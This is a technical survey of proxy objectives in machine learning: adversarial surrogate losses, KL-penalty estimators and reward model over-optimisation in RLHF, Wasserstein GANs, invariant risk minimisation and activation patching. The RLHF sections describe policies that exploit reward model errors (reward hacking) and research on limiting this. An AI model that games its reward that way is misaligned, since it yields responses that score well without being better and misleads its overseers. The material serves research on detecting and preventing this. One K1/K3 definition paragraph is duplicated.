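A surrogate is the smooth loss that training minimises in place of the error rate. It is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error rate, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

In ordinary classification with two labels, +1 and −1, a model computes a score s and predicts its sign. A margin loss φ(ys), such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−ys), depends only on the product of the score and the correct label y. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex margin loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. To see why the slope matters, suppose an input has label +1 with probability η. Its average loss is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s), which has slope (2η − 1)φ′(0) at s = 0. If η is above ½, this slope is negative, so a small positive score lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex, its minimum must lie at a positive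 score, so the model predicts the more likely label.

This guarantee fails when an attacker can move the input. Suppose the label of some input is a fair coin toss. A model whose score has the same sign everywhere within the attacker's reach is wrong half the time, which is the best possible error rate. If the score instead varies between −0.01 and +0.01 within that reach, the attacker can always find a nearby point with the wrong sign, so the model is always wrong. But its average logistic loss under attack is only 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. A model that gives a constant score of 1 has a higher loss, 0.813, although it makes half as many errors. As the variation in the first model's score around zero shrinks, its loss approaches the minimum while its error rate stays at 100%.

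The same problem affects every convex margin loss. Convexity means that ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is never below φ(0), so a score of zero always achieves the lowest loss for an input whose two labels are equally likely. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) uses this argument to prove that no convex margin loss has the property needed for consistency under attack. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had proved this for linear models, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the result to neural networks, including when training uses the worst loss within the attacker's reach.

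Some non-convex losses fail too. For the sigmoid loss, φ(s) = 1/(1 + e^s), φ(s) and φ(−s) always add up to 1, so when both labels are equally likely, every score has the same average loss, including zero. Shifting the curve can fix this. With φ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(s−2)), the average loss on such an input is 0.88 at a score of zero but only 0.52 at a score of 5. However, non-convex losses are harder to minimise reliably.

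These theorems remove a guarantee for convex losses, but they don't show that such losses fail on real data, where few labels are as random as a coin toss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links the consistency of a loss to whether the data have a unique best robust classifier. The coin-toss example has no unique best classifier, since always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good. Adversarial training with cross-entropy, which is convex in the scores, also remained the strongest practical defence through the re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020.

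Better surrogates have brought modest gains so far. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops smooth adversarial losses with a different kind of guarantee, one specific to the family of models being trained. In tests on three image datasets, its loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by at least 0.6 percentage points over TRADES, a widely used training loss, without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. By comparison, the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls by 18 points under AutoAttack.

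## Keeping a trained model close to a reference model

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and enough training against one can leave the language model writing nonsense that scores well. To limit this, developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

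E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where R is the reward, π is the model in training (called the policy), π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from text much like the reference model's, so it should be most reliable on text of that kind.

The target is harmful drift, meaning change that raises the reward without improving the responses. KL divergence is a proxy that counts every change, harmful or not. Computing it exactly for long responses is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from samples. The gradient that the software then uses to update the policy's weights may not be the gradient of the KL divergence.

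### Accurate estimates with wrong gradients

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a token sampled from the policy, let r be the reference's probability for it divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators are

K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Two common estimators of the KL divergence use r, the reference model's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. K1 is −log r, and k3 is r − 1 − log r. Both average to the true KL divergence because r − 1 averages zero over the policy's samples. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many programmers prefer it.

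Suppose there are only two tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5) while the reference gives them (0.8, 0.2).

| Token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.470 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.316 |
| Average | | | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The policy computes its probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. The gradient of the true KL divergence with respect to A's logit is −0.347, so a correct penalty raises this logit and moves the policy towards the reference.

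Some programs add the estimator to the loss and differentiate it. This treats the sampled token as fixed and measures how its estimate changes with the logit. For K1, the result is +0.5 when the token is A and −0.5 when it is B, which averages to zero. The average is zero for any policy because probabilities sum to one, so K1 in the loss applies no penalty and only adds noise. K3 in the loss gives −0.30, which is the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

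Differentiating the loss doesn't account for how changing the logits also changes which tokens the policy samples. Other programs capture this by subtracting the estimate from the reward, so training makes tokens with high estimates less likely. Using K1 in the reward gives the correct value, −0.347, while using K3 gives −0.047. The full gradient is the sum of the loss and reward parts, so using K3 in both places is also correct.

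K3 in the reward can even push in the wrong direction. If the policy drifts to (0.05, 0.95), the true gradient for A's logit is −0.21, but K3 in the reward gives +0.54. K3 is very large for tokens that are much rarer under the policy than under the reference, so when the policy does produce A, the penalty pushes A's probability down further.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found such errors in open-source projects and in the pseudocode of influential papers. They also examined a third estimator, ½(ln r)². In the two-token case it averages 0.265, which is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it in the loss gives exactly the correct gradient, −0.347. How accurately an estimator measures the divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work as a penalty.

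Their analysis also shows that K3's effect in the loss is accidental. The term r − 1 is included only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the average estimate correct. In the loss, however, doubling the term doubles the penalty, and dropping the term removes the penalty entirely.

The early tokens in a response affect which tokens follow. A penalty computed separately for each token in the loss leaves out this effect, so even correct per-token gradients add up to only part of the gradient for the whole response.

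### How the four configurations trained

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how these errors affect training in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each estimator in each position, using four penalty strengths.

| Configuration | Gradient in the two-token case (correct: −0.347) | Training |
|---|---|---|
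| K1 in the reward | −0.347 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some strengths |
| K3 in the reward | −0.047 | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| K3 in the loss | −0.300 | Stable |

When training with K1 in the loss was stable, the Qwen model performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. K3 in the loss is the popular choice and was used in the original version of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. Training with K3 was stable despite its bias, probably because KL(π_ref‖π) is also smallest when the policy matches the reference, so its gradient still pulls the policy toward the reference.

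K1 in the reward nevertheless gave better final models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen, average accuracy was 6.21% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). Shah and colleagues also tested K3 in both the reward and the loss, which corrects its gradient, and this too beat K3 in the loss alone. They measured the models' divergence from the reference and the randomness of their responses, but could not explain the advantage with either.

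These experiments provide little evidence about whether a correct gradient prevents reward exploitation, because the reward came from checking the final answer against the known one, which leaves much less to exploit than a reward model does. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and in a separate test on code reasoning, training with no penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from slightly outdated versions of the policy. None of the four configurations has a correct gradient in that setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

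The best configuration also depends on the rest of the algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that including the KL penalty in the reward before this step distorts the objective, and they report that training collapsed when they did so. For example, if every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels β, so a tiny β has as much effect as a large one. They instead add the penalty after the division, penalizing each token for its own K1 value and those of all later tokens. These findings are compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, who used algorithms that subtract an average but don't divide by the standard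 deviation.

K3 in the loss is not always stable either. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained a language model that fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training collapsed with K1, made little progress with K3, and was stable with the squared estimator. They attribute K3's failure to the ratio r, which can become very large when computed over a whole response.

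### Over-optimisation at a known KL divergence

Even an exact KL penalty might not prevent harmful drift. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested this with a known ground truth. A 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

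The true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL, and constants a and b that depend on the small reward model, it followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, and
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which corresponds to four times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

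Adding a KL penalty did not change the true score at a given distance from the reference model, so it had the same effect on that score as stopping training early. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and target. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

KL divergence also measured the amount of optimisation poorly. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy only 5.9 nats from the reference model, while reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to improve the true score and to over-optimise. A limit that is safe for one method can therefore be too loose or too strict for another. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL divergence without doing harm.

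How far a policy can safely move also depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of the reference's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which also underlies mutual information estimates, the policy's gain in true reward satisfies

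t × gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

for every positive t. The best choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 KL), so a policy that moves 2 nats can improve by at most two standard deviations.

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. Combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(KL, ln(1 + 2M))),

if every response in the data is relevant to the prompt, and less otherwise. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is equivalent to 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats, which raises the maximum gain by 8%. Moving further than the data support brings no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation.

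Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit σ√(2 KL) relies on extreme rewards being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

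Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and produce responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by about 15, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses, the reward would rise by the same amount at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, this increase would require a KL divergence of about 150 nats. In both heavy-tailed cases, nearly all responses are the same as before, so average true quality hardly changes.

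The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They examined scores for tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have diverged from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

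Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is both light-tailed and independent of true quality. The over-optimisation curves contradict this prediction, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error is not independent.

For example, suppose true quality follows a bell curve and the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Suppose also that these errors have twice the spread of quality. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, and selecting for higher scores never raises average quality by much more than one standard deviation.

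### Penalising unusual states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. To compute chi-squared divergence, one takes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averages it over the policy's behaviour, and subtracts one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so it penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference much less. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that targets errors above 1,000 and 100 million for the one that targets errors above a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most σ√χ², provided only that the reward has a finite variance σ² under the reference.

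They measure divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose may end up far outside the healthy range.

Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r across the situations and actions of the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

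true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. The formula guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is positive.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone did serious harm. The table shows true rewards, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over situations and actions |
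|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The largest benefits came in tasks with many steps. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, so the last row compares only the two divergences. The difference of 0.13 there is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The distinction between situations and actions matters more for language models that work as agents over many turns. The comparison also selects each method's penalty strength by true reward, which a developer would not have.

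The proposed divergence is hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference's. The estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as critic-based estimates of mutual information.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which changes the guarantee to

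true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the numerical example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. In the paper's experiments, the new method also did better in the worst case. Neither guarantee applies to situations that the reference model never reaches, because a correlation measured on the reference model's behaviour gives no information about rewards there.

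Another option is to stop measuring distance from a reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which did better in most of its tests with reward models. With the strongest reward model, which was exploited less often, keeping the KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference worked slightly better.

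### Wasserstein GANs

Training with K3 in the loss is stable, even though it follows the gradient of a different divergence. Wasserstein GANs, a method for generating images, may be a case where a poor approximation works better than an accurate one. A generator network produces images and a critic network scores them. The Wasserstein distance between real and generated images is the largest difference in average score that a critic can achieve if its score never changes faster than the image does. In 2017, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed training the critic to widen the difference in average score and the generator to narrow it.

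In practice, the critic is a particular network trained for only a few steps at a time on small batches of images. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues argue in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) that the resulting loss is not a meaningful approximation of the distance. When they approximated the distance more accurately, the generated images were worse.

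They argue that even an accurate Wasserstein distance would be a bad training objective, partly because it compares images pixel by pixel and partly because training compares small batches. As a simplified example of the problem with batches, suppose real images are points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random real images are almost always about 1.41 apart, but the blurred average of all images, at the centre, is exactly 1 from each real image. A batch of identical blurs is therefore closer to a batch of real images than a second batch of real images is. A generator that minimised this distance would learn to produce the blur.

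Large enough batches would correct this, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A critic network that cannot compute the batch distance accurately may instead respond to features that make images look real. This would explain why the method works, but would also mean that Wasserstein theory cannot guarantee the method's results.

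## Learning predictors that stay valid across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for training predictors that keep working when conditions change, can fail because of a poor approximation, whereas a poor approximation may be the reason Wasserstein GANs work. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* for problems like the cow detector that relies on grass. They assume that the training data come from several known environments, such as different countries. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that a detector should not rely on it.

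The target is low error in the worst environment the predictor could meet, including environments with no training data. Nobody can measure this error, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims for invariance instead. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, in the hope that such a representation keeps only the causes of the label.

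For example, suppose a cause X₁ produces Y with added noise of variance σ², and Y produces an effect X₂ with added noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(σ² + 1). The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11 in an environment where σ² = 10, but 1/21 and 20/21 where σ² = 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments. This prediction is less accurate on the training data, but it still works if something changes X₂.

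### From the ideal objective to IRMv1

Let Φ be the representation, w the classifier that acts on it, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. IRM's objective has two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimising Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

With squared loss or cross-entropy, the constraint means that inputs with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. Checking this requires solving a separate training problem for each environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the constraint.

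They allowed only linear classifiers and replaced the constraint with a penalty. An obvious penalty is the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this distance can jump when Φ removes a spurious feature, because the best classifier needs an enormous weight on a feature that Φ has shrunk almost to zero. They therefore penalised the squared norm of the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to w. For a convex loss, this is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier for that environment.

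Training could still lower this penalty by scaling Φ down and w up, without changing any prediction. To prevent this, they fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A finite λ only discourages violations of the constraint, but the restriction to linear classifiers weakens the constraint more. With squared loss, a Φ that satisfies the ideal constraint can be chosen so that inputs with prediction o have an average label of o, for every value of o and in every environment. IRMv1's penalty is zero whenever E[oy] = E[o²] in each environment, which means only that multiplying all predictions by a constant would not improve them. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, point out that both sides of this equation can change between environments,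 so it does not force anything to stay constant. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a non-invariant predictor could have zero penalty, but they left open whether the ordinary loss would always rule such predictors out.

### The two-bit example

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not capture invariance. In their example, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input x₁ is a copy of y whose sign is flipped with probability α in every environment, and x₂ is a copy whose sign is flipped with a probability β that varies between environments. The example simplifies Coloured MNIST, an image test from the original IRM paper in which a handwritten digit's shape is a stable clue to the label and its colour is an unstable one.

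Take the predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. With squared loss, the penalty in an environment is zero if

w₁² + w₂² + 2abw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bw₂.

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another, with a different b, leaves 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives either the invariant predictor ax₁ or a predictor that always outputs zero. The other is

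w₁ = 1/(2a), w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)),

which uses the unstable bit. It exists only if a² is above 1/2, so α must be below about 0.146 or above 0.854.

IRMv1 succeeds when α = 0.25 and the training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Here a² is only 0.25, so a strong penalty leads to the invariant predictor, 0.5x₁. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) follows x₂ because it is more predictive than x₁ in both environments. In a test environment with β = 0.9, the ordinary predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time. Its loss, half the squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor.

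IRMv1 fails when α = 0.1 and the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. With a strong penalty, it selects 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂, which has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, 0.8x₁.

| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
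| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty misses this because two errors cancel. When both bits are +1, IRMv1's predictor outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, it outputs 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Its predictions are too large in magnitude when the bits agree and too small when they disagree, and rescaling them all would not help in either environment.

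More data would not solve the problem, because the calculation already uses exact probabilities. More training environments would not help either if β stays below 0.28 in all of them. A stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on x₂.

The failure affects only how confident the predictions are. All three trained predictors in the table have the same sign as x₁, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the difference. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1's test loss was about the same as that of ordinary training, although the theory predicts it would be higher.

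They also found that even the ideal objective can choose a predictor that does poorly in the worst environments. In another example, two features each have an invariant link to the label. A predictor based on one has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A predictor based on the other does slightly better in the training environments, so IRM chooses it, but in the worst environments it is no better than always predicting zero. Invariance is therefore itself a proxy for low worst-case error.

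### How many environments IRM needs

Real data contain many unstable features, and IRM may need at least as many environments to discard them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. All features are normally distributed. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, a linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint is guaranteed to discard the environmental features only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

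A combination of environmental features can look stable across the training environments and still fail in a new one. Suppose there are two such features, each with variance 1. For the label +1, they average (1, 3) in one training environment and (3, 1) in the other, and for the label −1 the averages have the opposite sign. Their sum averages 4 for the label +1 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a new environment where the averages for +1 are (−3, −1), the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment would almost certainly have shown that the sum's relationship to the label also varies.

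For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, this predictor can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs. The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like the ordinary one on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

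The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Still, it means that a low penalty on the training data is weak evidence of how a predictor will perform in distant environments, which are the ones IRM was designed for.

### Benchmark results

In the original Coloured MNIST experiment, IRMv1 classified 66.9% of images correctly in a test environment where the link between colour and label was reversed, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. The best possible invariant predictor would score 75%. But Kamath and colleagues note that the researchers had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by its performance in the test environment, which a developer facing unknown conditions can't do. There was no known principled way to choose λ, the weight on IRMv1's invariance penalty.

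Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two members of the original IRM team, later built DomainBed, a benchmark that compares such methods under the same rules for choosing settings. They found that ordinary training, with current models and data augmentation, performed as well as the best methods of the time. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of settings matters. Under DomainBed's protocol, with settings chosen by accuracy in the training environments, IRMv1 scored 9.9% in Coloured MNIST's reversed environment and ordinary training scored 10.0%. Choosing settings this way works against invariance because accuracy in the training environments favours predictors that use colour.

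Results on naturally occurring changes were also poor. Chen and colleagues report that IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training on five of six datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with such changes. On wildlife photographs, it scored 15.1, compared with 30.8 for ordinary training. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where its accuracy on the worst group was 66.3%, compared with 56.0%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a similar finding for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM gave little improvement on naturally occurring data, and its performance depended on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was.

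### Repairs and favourable settings

Most of these results are evidence against IRMv1, not against invariance as a goal. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) still uses the IRM objective to argue for invariance, and several researchers have tried to find a better proxy for it.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments. In the failed two-bit example, IRMv1's predictor has training losses of 0.15 and 0.17, while the invariant predictor has 0.18 in both, so the penalty separates them. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined objective recovers exactly the invariant predictors for every value of α. But the penalty can count against the invariant predictor if some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, that predictor has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

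Huh and Baidya instead require E[oy] to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example, E[oy] is aw₁ + bw₂, which is constant across environments only if w₂ = 0. Their method assumes that the frequencies of the labels and the stable features do not change between environments, which the original IRM does not require. On two datasets of natural photographs, neither their method nor IRMv1 significantly improved on ordinary training. Huh and Baidya attribute this to too little overlap between the environments.

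Some of IRMv1's failures come from the optimiser. A strong penalty often drives the model to output zero for every input, which always has zero penalty. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) calculates that in a simple two-layer model, the penalty near zero output grows only with the fourth power of the weights, so it does little to suppress a spurious feature early in training. Huh and Baidya replaced the fixed penalty with one that grows as violations accumulate, and IRMv1's test accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose from 23% to 66%.

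Chen and colleagues developed an optimiser that adjusts the balance between the ordinary loss and the two penalties during training. Their combined objective, trained with this optimiser, beat ordinary training on four of the six WILDS datasets, but on two of those four the margin was smaller than the variation between runs.

IRMv1 itself works well when researchers can construct suitable environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added misleading clues to three text datasets in three ways, varied their strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training because it didn't use clues that were still useful there.

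They also sampled real biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for a profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRMv1.

These conditions favour the method, because the researchers knew which clue was misleading and made sure its strength varied. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which left much less room for non-linear predictors like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models and naturally occurring environments to future work.

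The penalty's strength was still hard to choose even here. In film reviews with actors' names added as misleading clues to the reviewer's opinion, λ = 10 raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, accuracy fell to 70.4%, but a misleading name lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, compared with 18.6 under ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that the 4.9 is partly due to opposite effects on positive and negative reviews cancelling out.

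## Measuring the causal effect of a model component

IRM is meant to find the features of the data that cause a label. Similarly, researchers who study language model internals look for the parts of a model that cause a given output. A probe can't identify these parts, because it can detect information that the model stores but never uses. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output.

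The components tested are usually attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, or MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. The researcher records how much this changes the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", usually measured as the difference between the two logits, and repeats the patched run for every component.

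This procedure is called noising if the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one, because it puts a corrupted value into a clean run. It tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer.

The choice of prompts determines what either test can find. These two prompts are both in English, so patching between them won't locate the components that represent the language, but patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would. Some researchers insert zeros or average activations instead of activations from another prompt, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that these take the model too far from activations it could produce.

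### What noising and denoising measure

The target is the effect on the output that passes through one component, M. Let Y(a) be the output measure on the clean prompt a, Y(a′) the same measure on the corrupted prompt a′, and Y(a, M(a′)) the result of running the clean prompt with M set to its corrupted value. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities:

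- denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = PIE
- noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = PIE + INT

PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the effect that passes through M while everything that bypasses M keeps its corrupted value. INT is the interaction between M and its bypass:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

It measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers around it.

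The two directions can give very different results, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gate example. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Whether the output is A AND B or A OR B, it is also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

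In the AND gate, corrupting A alone destroys the output, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. In the OR gate, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, but restoring A alone recovers the output. The same is true of B. Noising, which measures the effect of corrupting each input, therefore gives the AND gate's inputs a total effect of 2, although the output changed by only 1, and gives the OR gate's inputs no effect. Averaging the effects of corrupting and restoring gives every input ½, which sums to the correct total but no longer distinguishes the gates.

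Patching results are easy to misread for this reason. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes a denoising experiment and takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But denoising only input A of an AND gate also leaves the output unchanged, even though A carries information the model needs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses noising by default and scales the result so that 1.0 means patching a component completely removes the model's preference. Both inputs of an AND gate would score 1.0, so two components with that score aren't necessarily independent causes.

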